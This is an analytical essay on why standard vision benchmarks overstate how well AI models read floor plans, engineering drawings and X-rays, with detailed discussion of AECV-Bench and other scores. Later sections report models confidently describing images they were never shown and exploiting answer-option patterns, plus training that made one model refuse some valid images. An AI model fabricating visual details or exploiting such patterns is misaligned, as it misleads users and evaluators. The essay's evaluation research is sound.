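# Why standard vision benchmarks can overstate how well AI models read technical images

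## What standard tests measure and what technical images demand

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with known answers. The most widely used benchmarks consist of photographs, scanned forms, charts and textbook figures, and the best models now score about as well as people on several of them. Technical images such as floor plans, circuit diagrams and X-rays are harder because they rely on symbols and conventions that readers must learn. A model that does very well on the standard benchmarks can do badly on these images.

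OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.84% on a college-level exam with pictures, according to Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* leaderboard (2026). The same model averaged 52.65% on questions about large engineering drawings in *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The scores are not strictly comparable, because the drawing questions are open-ended while the exam is multiple choice with four options, so blind guessing would score about 25%. But this difference in format seems unlikely to explain the whole 36-point gap.

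### How a model takes in an image

A language model divides text into small units called tokens and represents each one as a long list of numbers. An image has to be converted into the same form. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual design. A visual encoder cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then uses a step called self-attention to adjust each patch's numbers based on all the other patches, so that a patch showing part of a wheel can carry some information about the car around it. The language model receives the resulting lists, called visual tokens, together with the question. It writes its answer one token at a time, drawing each token tᵢ from the probability distribution p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v), where v stands for the visual tokens and t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁ for the text so far.

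Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a small example in which the model may use at most 10 tokens for an image. The software first resizes the image to the closest fit under that limit, a grid of 2 by 4 blocks, each 48 pixels square, keeping its proportions as closely as possible. Each block holds nine patches, so the encoder processes 72 patches. The model then pools the encoder's output for every nine patches into one token, and the language model receives eight tokens.

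Gemma 4 allows between 70 and 1,120 tokens per image. Each token covers a block of 48 × 48 pixels, so even the top setting covers only about 2.6 million pixels. An architectural sheet of ordinary proportions that is 6,800 pixels long, the median length in LED-BENCH, has to be shrunk to about a third of that length or less, which loses fine detail. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no encoder and passes each block to the language model after a single matrix multiplication. But it still represents the image with a limited number of tokens, and any answer that depends on a detail missing from those tokens is a guess.

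### The standard tests and their scores

In its basic form, visual question answering (VQA) pairs a photograph with a written question, such as Vo's example, "How many people are on the boat?" The answer is usually a word or a short phrase, and the scorer compares it with a reference answer. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, counted an answer on GQA, a VQA test, as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen group published a model card for Qwen3.8-27B that reports scores on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world images, of 85.9 for that model and 86.9 for Qwen3.7-Plus.

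In a captioning test, the model gets a general prompt such as "Describe this image in one sentence" instead of a question about the image. The best-known test uses photographs from a collection called COCO and has 5,000 test images, each with 40 human reference sentences (*Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, 2025). A common score, CIDEr, measures how many short runs of words a caption shares with the references, giving more weight to rarer, more informative runs. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) points out that a wrong caption can therefore score high. If a caption puts the dog to the left of the car when it is on the right, nearly all the words still match. *CapProbe* (2026) similarly argues that word-overlap scores cannot check relations, negation, or whether an attribute belongs to the right region of the image. This may not matter much for a photograph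 of a beach, but it does for a technical drawing, because relations and attributes are most of its content.

TextVQA uses photographs with writing in them, and a typical question might be "What number is on the front of the bus?" DocVQA uses scanned business documents, such as letters, forms, tables and reports. It has about 50,000 questions on 12,767 images, and a typical one might be "What is the date on this invoice?" DocVQA scores answers by average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS). The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The scorer divides this distance by the length of the longer string, subtracts the result from 1, and takes the best match among the acceptable answers. An answer of "1937" where the document has "1987" has one wrong character out of four, so it earns 0.75. Such partial credit is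 sensible for a slip in copying a surname but would be strange for a dimension on a drawing.

Some models now score almost as high as humans on DocVQA, so the test has little room left to measure progress. *NEXT* (2026) reports a human score of 98.11 on the test set, against 97.28 for its own 8-billion-parameter model and 97.25 for the much larger Qwen3-VL. GPT-5.5 scored 93.3 in *Harness Compilation* (2026), on 3,568 test items with images limited to 2,048 pixels. The best text-extraction model in the 2021 paper that introduced the test scored 0.665, or 66.5 on the same scale, according to *Capability-Routed Visual Retrieval and Evidence Threading for Long-Context Document Question Answering* (2026).

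ChartQA consists of questions about charts and plots, such as "In which year did exports first exceed imports?" Scorers compare each answer with a reference answer, often allowing a small margin of error for numbers. The same paper on document retrieval reports ChartQA scores of 90.1 for its own model, which has fewer than 10 billion parameters, and 87.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Small differences on these tests deserve little trust. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) reports that the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored lower than the older Qwen2-VL-7B on both TextVQA (77.0 against 84.3) and ChartQA (70.7 against 83.0). The newer model seems unlikely to read that much worse. Text matching also depends on how a model words its answer, which may explain much of the difference. Some developers no longer report these tests. Qwen's August model card omits COCO, TextVQA, DocVQA and ChartQA,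 so recent figures come mostly from papers about smaller models.

The last family consists of exam-style tests. MMMU has 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, from art to engineering, according to the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), and its images include charts, maps, diagrams and chemical formulas. MMMU Pro is a later version designed to reduce shortcuts and guessing. A sample question on the Vals AI page offers four explanations for a trend shown in an image, among them Mongol invasions and the spread of pathogens along the Silk Road. The model picks a letter, and the score is the share of correct answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.64% on September 1, 2026, compared with 64.01% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Vals AI has since retired the test as saturated. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini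 4 Carbon at 89% each. Human experts scored between 76.2% and 88.6% on the original MMMU, not the Pro version, so it is slightly imprecise to say that models have passed the best experts.

### Two senses of perception

People discussing benchmark results often call the standard tests "perception" tests, a word that covers two abilities that need not go together. One is reading and recognising, such as making out the words on a form or recognising a horse in a photograph. The other is seeing fine detail, such as where a line begins and ends, whether two lines touch, how many small marks there are and which one is to the left. People with normal sight have both abilities and rarely notice the difference. A model that is excellent at the first may be poor at the second, and a test made of forms and photographs would hardly show it.

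In the Gemma 4 report, Google DeepMind tested the same models with at most 1,120 visual tokens per image and again with at most 280, which cuts the available pixels to a quarter. The 31-billion-parameter model's score on MMMU Pro fell only from 76.9 to 75.8. On InfographicVQA, which uses posters crowded with text and graphics, the same model fell from 92.0 to 82.8, and the 12-billion-parameter model fell from 88.4 to 58.7. Most MMMU Pro questions seem not to depend on fine detail. InfographicVQA clearly does, but the detail there is probably mostly small print, so even that result largely reflects how well the models read text.

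Two models can score almost the same on MMMU Pro and differ by more than 50 points on BabyVision, a test of elementary visual skills such as following one line through a tangle or spotting which of several near-identical shapes differs. On Vals AI's MMMU Pro board, Qwen3.8-27B scores 83.93% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 83.87%. On BabyVision, without code tools, Qwen reports 65.7 for its own model and 12.6 for Claude. The older Qwen3.6-27B scored 28.9, so these skills are also changing fast between model generations.

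DocVQA shows a much weaker version of the same pattern. In the *NEXT* comparison, Qwen3-VL scores 98.37 on questions about forms, 93.37 on figures and diagrams, and 92.58 on photographs inside documents, while people score between 97 and 99 on all three. Most of this drop doesn't show in the average because forms and tables make up so much of office paperwork.

### What a drawing requires of its reader

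*AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of building drawings, includes questions about a plan of Apple's headquarters, a large circular building. That plan alone shows most of what a technical drawing involves.

Some of the work is plain reading. A model that does well on DocVQA should easily find the scale, 1 inch to 64 feet, in the title block, the panel of printed details that identifies a sheet. Using the scale also requires checking the sheet size, because the scale is marked as applying at Arch E1, which is 30 by 42 inches. Anyone who measures a reduced copy without correcting for its size will get every distance wrong.

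The next question is how many section callouts the sheet has. These are small marks that show where an imaginary cut passes through the building and which drawing gives the view along it. There are three, but that number isn't printed on the sheet. To count them, a reader has to know the symbol, find every instance among hundreds of other lines and avoid counting any twice.

Symbols come with conventions, the shared rules that give a line or mark its meaning. Elsewhere in the benchmark, models count the doors and windows on ordinary floor plans, and the instructions show how much a simple count takes for granted:

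- A door is an opening drawn with an arc, which traces the swing of the leaf. A double door counts as two.
- Sliding closet doors do not count as doors, and a garage entrance counts as neither a door nor a window.
- French doors and large glazed openings count as windows. So do sliding openings.
- Several windows side by side with no gap between them count as one.

Not every architect would choose the same rules, and a builder would not call French doors windows. But the model receives the rules in its prompt, so the difficulty is applying them to the lines on the page. Bedrooms and toilets are easier because their names are often printed inside the room.

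Technical images also require binding, which means tying a printed value or label to the object it describes. A dimension sits in white space between thin extension lines, and the reader has to follow those lines to learn which two walls it measures between. On a mechanical drawing, the note "4× Ø8" may point at only one of the four holes it specifies. A model can read every character of such a note correctly but attach it to the wrong part, and its answer would still be scored as correct on a test of text reading.

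Mechanical drawings also require the reader to match views. They show one object from the front, from above and from the side, and a hole that appears as a circle in one view appears as a pair of dashed lines in another. Neither view alone determines the shape. Many of the harder questions from Li and colleagues require the reader to combine evidence from different views or from distant parts of a large sheet. In their transportation drawings, the reader may have to trace a route through a network in the right order.

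Finally, drawings refer to each other. The callouts on the Apple plan carry labels such as P-10.03, and in a real project the reader would turn to the drawing with that label to see how that part of the building fits together. Kondratenko and colleagues gave models one image at a time, and they note that their benchmark does not test reading across drawings.

Each of these steps relies on the ones before it, and an engineer usually can't use an answer that is three-quarters right. Li and colleagues therefore give a response a point only if all the essential engineering content is correct. A wrong number or a value attached to the wrong object earns nothing. This scoring makes their test harsher than DocVQA regardless of the images, so a lower score on it doesn't necessarily mean that the images are harder to read.

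There are three main views about why models do worse on such images. Kondratenko and colleagues hold that the popular tests mostly reward reading text and recognising objects, so a high score is little evidence of skill with drawings. A harsher view is that the scores overstate how well models see at all, because models can answer many questions from language and background knowledge while failing at simple tasks involving lines, counts and positions. The more hopeful view is that general progress is closing the gap, as each new generation of models improves on technical images along with everything else.

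## The case that standard tests mostly reward reading

Kondratenko and colleagues published AECV-Bench in January 2026 to test whether vision-language models can read the drawings that architects, engineers and builders use. They concluded that the best models are already useful for finding text on a drawing but can't reliably count the doors in it. They also rely mainly on these results to argue that the popular tests reward other skills.

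### The argument

In the popular tests, a model usually has to name something, describe it, or find a printed value and copy it out. Kondratenko and colleagues agree that models have become very good at this, but they object to treating a captioning score, or a single "vision score", as sufficient evidence in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

This description fits DocVQA, TextVQA and the captioning tests well. It fits ChartQA and MMMU less well, because some ChartQA questions require comparing two lines on a plot and MMMU includes engineering diagrams. Counting how many questions in each test depend on a symbol would make this premise much better supported.

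Production drawings differ because much of their information has no words attached. A window, for instance, may be only a few thin parallel lines. Kondratenko and colleagues describe a plan as a graph, or network, of rooms, doors, windows and grid lines and the relations between them. They add that the symbols vary with the drafting standard and the style of the drawing, so a model can't rely on memorising one shape for each object.

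A good score on images that mainly test reading need not carry over to images that test whether a model can interpret a drawing. People are a reasonable guide here. Anyone who can count the doors on a floor plan can also read the room names, but many people who read well can't interpret the plan. Kondratenko and colleagues suspect that models have the same difficulty because their training data contains few computer-aided design (CAD) drawings. That's plausible, but they infer it from their own test results, so it can't also count as independent evidence for those results.

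The argument supports only the weak conclusion that success on one kind of test need not carry over to the other. The two kinds of score could still rise together from one model to the next, simply because better-trained models tend to be better at everything.

### The arithmetic of a blended score

A small example with invented numbers shows how a test score can mislead even when every question in the test is fair. Suppose a model answers 95% of reading questions correctly and 35% of questions about symbols. If a share w of the questions are about reading, the overall score is

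score = w × 0.95 + (1 − w) × 0.35.

The same model scores 0.83 on a test that is 80% reading and 0.53 on a job that is 30% reading. The drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of questions.

The mix also affects comparisons between models. Suppose a second model reads slightly worse than the first (0.95 against 0.99) but is much better with symbols (0.50 against 0.35). On the test they tie at 0.86. On the job the second model leads 0.63 to 0.54, but a buyer who looked only at the test would have no reason to prefer it.

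A model could do worse on real work than the formula suggests, because many questions about a drawing require both reading a value and matching it to the right object. If every question required both, and the model's failures at each were independent, it would be right only 0.95 × 0.35 = 33% of the time.

Some jobs in a construction firm, though, are mostly reading, and a document benchmark is probably a decent guide to how well a model will do them. Kondratenko and colleagues recommend models for such jobs, for instance comparing drawings with the written specification to find likely conflicts, or sending a query to the right department. They suggest that models could handle around 90% of the reading and organising and leave people the rest, but that figure looks like an estimate, not a measurement. They don't recommend using a model without human checks to produce counts that go straight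 into a cost estimate.

### What AECV-Bench measured

The counting half of the benchmark uses 120 floor plans. The model receives each plan with the counting rules and returns the number of doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets. The main score is exact-match accuracy, the share of plans on which the model's count equals the reference count. Kondratenko and colleagues also report the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is the size of the miss divided by the true number, averaged over all plans. A model that counts 9 doors on a plan with 12 has an error of 25% on that plan.

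The ten models date from 2025 or, at the latest, early January 2026. Each cell below gives exact-match accuracy, then average percentage error.

| Model | Doors | Windows | Bedrooms | Toilets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.39 (15.0%) | 0.34 (20.4%) | 0.89 (4.8%) | 0.82 (11.9%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (20.0%) | 0.27 (24.7%) | 0.91 (4.6%) | 0.76 (18.1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.16 (30.7%) | 0.16 (37.3%) | 0.91 (2.8%) | 0.76 (21.1%) |
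| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.09 (35.1%) | 0.17 (42.8%) | 0.73 (14.6%) | 0.67 (23.6%) |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 0.09 (39.9%) | 0.06 (51.7%) | 0.65 (14.3%) | 0.70 (57.3%) |
| Cohere Command A Vision | 0.10 (69.0%) | 0.08 (61.4%) | 0.60 (33.4%) | 0.55 (42.1%) |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.09 (41.1%) | 0.03 (40.8%) | 0.79 (13.4%) | 0.82 (18.5%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.09 (46.2%) | 0.10 (53.5%) | 0.76 (11.3%) | 0.81 (13.6%) |
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 VL | 0.12 (50.7%) | 0.18 (69.3%) | 0.70 (15.0%) | 0.75 (13.2%) |
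| Mistral Large 3 | 0.10 (51.8%) | 0.09 (62.4%) | 0.74 (26.6%) | 0.46 (22.1%) |

Every model counted both kinds of room more accurately than it counted doors or windows. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the ten, matched the bedroom count on 89% of plans and the door count on 39%. Six of the ten matched the door count on 10% of plans or fewer. With 120 plans, chance can move a score near 39% by about 9 points in either direction, so Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 on doors is somewhat uncertain. Gemini's 50-point gap between bedrooms and doors is far too large to be due to chance.

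Two of the paper's summary figures don't fit this table. The abstract puts accuracy on doors and windows at "often 0.40-0.55", but no model reached 0.40 on either. Kondratenko and colleagues give almost the same range in the body of the paper for the strongest models' *mean* over all four classes, so the abstract probably attaches it to the wrong quantity. The paper also gives Gemini 3 Pro a mean of 0.51, although its four scores average 0.61, and the other nine models' means are also lower than their scores imply. The means may include a fifth class that the table omits, but that's only a guess. The scores for single classes are the ones worth quoting, and they support the paper's case better than the abstract does.

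The other half of AECV-Bench consists of 192 written questions about 21 drawings, covering text reading, counting, spatial reasoning and comparison. A model judge marks each answer right or wrong against a reference answer, and people review the doubtful cases. The top models usually scored highest on text reading, from 0.70 to 0.95, and lowest on counting. They scored between 0.60 and the high 0.70s on spatial reasoning, and their comparison scores usually fell between their scores for text reading and spatial reasoning.

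These questions allow a cleaner comparison in one respect, because a single sheet can supply all four kinds. A faint scan or an unusual drafting style then affects reading and counting alike. But some of the spatial and counting questions may also test reading. One "spatial" question about the Apple plan asks where the general notes are, and a model can answer it by finding a printed heading in the top right corner. The three section callouts on the same plan have printed labels, so a model may be able to count them by reading. Reading ability probably raises the spatial reasoning and counting scores too, which would make the true gap wider than the reported one. The sample is also small. If the four kinds are about equally common, each score is based on roughly 50 questions and could easily be off by 10 points.

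Mechanical drawings cause the same kind of trouble as building plans. In *MechVQA*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that models that do well on general VQA are brittle on these drawings.

### Printed labels or longer counts

Kondratenko and colleagues argue that models score higher on rooms than on doors and windows because rooms are labelled. A model can count rooms by reading the names printed in them, but it has to recognise most doors and windows from lines. If this is right, the high room scores partly reflect reading, and the door and window scores are a better measure of how well models understand drawings.

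Models may score lower on doors than on bedrooms simply because homes have more doors, and a larger count is harder to get exactly right even if each object is equally easy to see. If a model handles each object correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it counts n objects correctly with probability pⁿ. At 5% error per object, it gets a count of 3 right 86% of the time and a count of 12 right only 54% of the time. A model could thus score 32 points lower on doors than on bedrooms without being any worse at recognising doors.

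Exact match and percentage error can diverge widely. *SITUATE* (2026), a paper about training models to count, cites a 2025 test by Guo and colleagues in which models counted up to 20 objects of mixed shapes. The best accuracy was only 60%, but the best models' counts were off by just 4% to 5%. The two figures are consistent under the formula if a typical image held about 11 objects.

The percentage errors in AECV-Bench should therefore be a fairer way to compare doors with bedrooms, since they don't grow just because there are more items to count. Doors still look harder than bedrooms for every model on this measure. The number of items can't explain gaps as large as those for Gemini 3 Pro (15.0% error on doors, 4.8% on bedrooms) and Claude Opus 4.5 (30.7% on doors, 2.8% on bedrooms).

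Toilets fit the paper's argument less well. They too are in rooms that often carry a label, but Gemini 3 Pro's error on them is 11.9%, not far below its error on doors, and GPT-5.2's errors on the two are nearly equal at 18.1% and 20.0%. Even so, both models' exact-match scores are more than 40 points higher on toilets than on doors. The extreme case is Amazon Nova 2 Lite, which has a larger percentage error on toilets than on doors but matches the toilet count on 70% of plans and the door count on 9%. A model has few chances to miscount when a plan has only one or two toilets, so it can be exactly right on most plans and far off on the others.

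Putting the two measures together gives a rough idea of how much length matters. Assume that every error is a missed object and that the misses are independent. The average percentage error e is then the chance of missing any one object, exact-match accuracy should be about (1 − e)ⁿ, and solving for n gives the typical number of objects on a plan:

| Class | n from Gemini 3 Pro's scores | n from GPT-5.2's scores |
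|---|---|---|
| Doors | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Windows | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Bedrooms | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Toilets | 1.6 | 1.4 |

These counts are plausible for a flat or a small house, and the two models' scores give nearly the same ones, so the crude assumptions may not be far off. The true counts are probably higher, though, because misses are likely to be concentrated in the most cluttered plans. That leaves more of the other plans exactly right, which makes the estimate of n too low.

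If the plans had only as many doors as toilets, and Gemini 3 Pro still missed 15% of the doors, it would match the door count on about 78% of plans, close to its 82% for toilets. If they had as many doors as bedrooms, it would match on about 68%, compared with 89% for bedrooms. So for Gemini, the larger number of doors explains nearly all of the gap between doors and toilets, and somewhat more than half of the gap between doors and bedrooms. For Claude Opus 4.5, by the same calculation, it explains only about a third of the gap between doors and bedrooms. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the exact-match table alone makes symbols look harder than they are.

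Tests on plain shapes offer another check, because the shapes have no labels and don't rely on drawing conventions. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models typically lose track at around five objects, even when they recognise the objects well. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) showed nine models black discs on a white background and estimated how many discs each could count before it gave the exact number less than 80% of the time. The limit was 6 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 150 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the plausible range for Gemini is 50 to 200. Past its limit, every model mostly counted too few, which gives some support to treating errors on floor plans as missed objects.

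Qwen3-VL-8B, which is also one of the ten models in AECV-Bench, may miscount doors mostly because there are too many of them. It would struggle with a plan that has eight doors even if each door were as plain as a dot. The number of doors can't be the main problem for the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro can count 50 dots, so it shouldn't have trouble counting as many things as a flat has doors, though the comparison isn't exact because Kondratenko and colleagues tested the slightly older Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro is less accurate on photographs than on dots. Jia and colleagues found that it gave the exact count on 92% of photographs with 2 to 10 objects and on 51% of those with 8 to 80. If the estimate of about six doors per plan is roughly right, the 92% is the relevant figure, and 39% on doors is much worse. A model like this probably miscounts because it has trouble telling which marks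 are doors.

Room labels could still explain why models count bedrooms better than doors, but that gap is smaller than the one in the exact-match table. Models might also count bedrooms well on a plan without any words, because a bedroom is a large region with a bed drawn in it, and a model can guess the usual number of bedrooms for a flat of a given size. One way to test the label explanation would be to erase the room names from the 120 plans and ask for the counts again. If the bedroom scores fell to the level of the door scores, that would be strong evidence that the models had relied on reading the names.

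### Rules that are not conventions

Kondratenko and colleagues describe the failures as failures to read "the graphical language" of plans, but some could be failures to follow instructions. The arc that marks a door is a real drawing convention, while some of the counting rules, such as treating French doors as windows, were made for this benchmark. A benchmark needs some rules like these, because otherwise two careful people would arrive at different counts. Still, a model that reads every line correctly but counts according to ordinary usage will lose marks.

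A model can lose all credit for two counts because it classifies one symbol differently from the benchmark. Under the benchmark's rules, a plan with eleven ordinary doors, one pair of French doors and eight windows has eleven doors and nine windows. A model that counts the French doors as doors will report at least twelve doors and eight windows, and it gets no credit for either count. The rules therefore lower the door and window scores, which the authors use as evidence of poor symbol reading, but don't affect the bedroom and toilet scores.

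How much this matters depends on how many of the 120 plans contain a French door, a sliding closet or a row of adjoining windows. It's unlikely to explain the errors of 40% or 50% that several models made on windows, but it could explain a fair part of Gemini 3 Pro's 15% error on doors. Kondratenko and colleagues do list errors that would be mistakes under any counting rule, such as misreading door swings, inventing fixtures and missing objects in crowded parts of a plan. They also report that models confuse windows with other openings, which is where the benchmark's counting rules differ from ordinary usage. They acknowledge that a small group of annotators set the reference counts and that some doors and rooms were ambiguous. An architect's score on the same plans, under the same rules, would be a useful comparison.

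### Later results

Kondratenko and colleagues planned to keep a public leaderboard with scores for new models. Their published table stops at Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and by November 2026 all three companies had released much stronger models. The scores of 0.39 and 0.34 are therefore the best a general model could do at the start of 2026, and current models may score higher.

Counting in photographs has clearly improved. On Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, updated on November 19, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% at high reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.3% at low. In one sample question, the model must count the 22 capsules left in a blister pack. Counting this many objects no longer seems to be much of an obstacle for the newest models, so a future failure to count doors would be harder to blame on the number of doors. But the samples show everyday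 and industrial scenes, where objects have their usual appearance and are not drawn as symbols.

*ARCH-B*, a test from September 2026, is closer to the subject and looks like evidence against this pessimism. Some of its questions involve matching a floor plan with an elevation, a drawing of the outside of a building seen straight on. This seems to require understanding the drawing, since copying out text would rarely be enough. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the right elevation for a plan 91% of the time, compared with 37% for the human participants.

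The 91% is less impressive because it is the best score among 25 models, and the best of so many reflects some good luck as well as skill. The average model scored only 50%. The human scores, about 35% over the whole test, are low enough to suggest that the participants were not used to reading plans or that the questions were confusing, so beating them is weak evidence of how a model compares with an architect.

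*When Should a Network Emit Geometry, and When Should It Detect It?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a July 2026 test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro converted 200 clean, computer-drawn floor plans into coordinates. Walls were scored with F1, which penalizes both missing a wall and reporting one that isn't there. Gemini scored 0.811 with a tolerance of 5% of the plan's frame, but only 0.472 with a tolerance of 1.5%. It had the layout roughly right, but the positions were only approximate. Counting doesn't require exact positions, so 0.811 is the relevant score here. But walls are usually the most prominent lines on a plan, and finding them doesn't show that a model can find the doors and windows.

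Zhang also trained a small specialised network on plans from the same collection. It reached 0.989 on doors and windows using images only 256 pixels wide. So, at least on clean plans, the lines contain nearly everything needed to find the doors and windows, even at low resolution.

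## The case that the scores overstate seeing itself

AECV-Bench accepts that vision-language models handle ordinary images well. Harsher critics doubt even that, and think drawings merely expose a weakness that photographs and textbook figures hide. As evidence, they cite models answering questions correctly without the image and failing at easy visual tasks. Either problem could occur without the other, since a model could use every image it receives and still see it badly.

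### The no-image baseline

The simplest check on an image test is to ask the same questions without the images. The score without images is the no-image baseline, and the difference between the two scores is the gain from the image. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly with the images and 50 without them, a gain of 30 points. Guessing would earn about 25 points, so the other 25 points of the baseline come from answering the text alone, using general knowledge, hints in the wording, or answers from the training data.

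The model may have used the image for every question, including the 50 it could have answered without it, so we can't conclude that it used the image for only 30. A high baseline mainly reflects a limitation of the test, which can't distinguish a model that uses the image from one that doesn't.

The problem was known by 2024, when the benchmark MMStar showed that a model could score 42.9% on MMMU without images, according to *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Cambrian-1, from the same year, introduced CV-Bench, a set of questions about 2D and 3D vision. MMMU-Pro tried to fix MMMU by removing questions that text-only models could solve.

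The repair was only partial. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMMU-Pro, the medical exam MedXpertQA-MM and the microscopy test MicroVQA, with and without the images. They then removed every question that any model had answered correctly without its image, and rescored the models on the rest. All figures below are percentages, and the no-image scores are calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers.

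| Test and model | With images | Without | Gain | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28.1 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 18.4 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 21.6 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 16.7 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 39.9 | 52.3 |
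| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 17.7 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 36.7 | 23.2 |

Asadi and colleagues summarise such results as a ratio, the no-image score divided by the normal score. Across six benchmarks, models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images. The ratio doesn't correct for guessing. VQA-RAD, one of the six, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. The paper also states that the no-image score exceeded the gain from adding images for every model on every test, but by its own counts Gemini 3 Pro is an exception on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA.

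On all three tests, Gemini 3 Pro gained about twice as much from the images as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Some of the difference may come from the newer model declining more often to answer without an image. But it also scored higher with the images, so most of its improvement seems to come from using them better.

The cleaning removed about three quarters of each test, and luck explains much of that too. If three models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the time. The scores on the remaining questions are more informative. On MMMU-Pro the models still got 67% to 73% right, so they evidently do use the images there. On MicroVQA they got 15% to 23%, about what they would get by guessing among five options. The remaining MicroVQA questions are bound to be hard, because all three models had failed to answer them correctly from the text alone,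 but the same is true of MMMU-Pro. So the case that scores overstate seeing looks much stronger for microscopy than for a general college exam, which is roughly what we would expect from the coverage argument.

### Describing an image that isn't there

Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a model's confident description of an image it was not given. They wrote 200 questions, such as which type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, and sent them to models without any images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included the kind of extra instructions that evaluators often add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

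GPT-5.1 also did worse when the prompt mentioned that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt did neither. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower with the request to guess in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. Test makers often use such a request to find questions that don't need the image, so they may be missing some. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model that behaves as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns in the test. The model may also put less work into its answer when asked to guess.

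Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public training questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat both the leading image models and the average radiologist. This strongly suggests that a high ReXVQA score doesn't show that a model can read X-rays. It is weaker evidence about the leading models, which hadn't had that training and did worse. The researchers say they aren't claiming that models never use images.

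Why would a model learn to ignore an image? Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace it to the standard training loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the right answer. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H stand for uncertainty. The best possible model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best possible model overall, by exactly

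H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. For a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common and the image determines the answer, it is 1 bit. If "yes" is right 95% of the time, it is only 0.29 bits, and training does much less to make the model use the image. Ahmed and colleagues add that training sets contain no missing or mismatched images, so models aren't trained to respond that they can't see what the question is about.

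The size of the effect depends heavily on the subject. Across ten fields, from chest X-rays to documents and video frames, Ahmed and colleagues found that including the image raised scores by between 1 and 77 points. They also trained models to refuse questions paired with blank or wrong images, which cut the rate of mirages on such inputs from 45–88% to 3–18%. But the training also made one model refuse 3.5% to 25% of valid images across four runs. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the right kind. In a drawing office, that would be a plan of the wrong floor, which is probably a more common mistake than a blank page.

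### Stress tests on medical questions

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. The normal scores alone don't show how little the JAMA result depended on the images.

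Clinicians then helped pick 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer from the text alone, many of them as bare as "What is the diagnosis?" With five options, random guessing would score about 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. GPT-4o had the lowest score without images, 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer, which was the most sensible behaviour.

The clue seems to have come from the wrong options. When Gu and colleagues replaced them with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, exactly chance, while its score with the image rose to 90.9%. The researchers conclude that models associate certain questions with certain sets of options, partly from memory. Another possibility is that exam writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so a good test-taker can work out what the options have in common.

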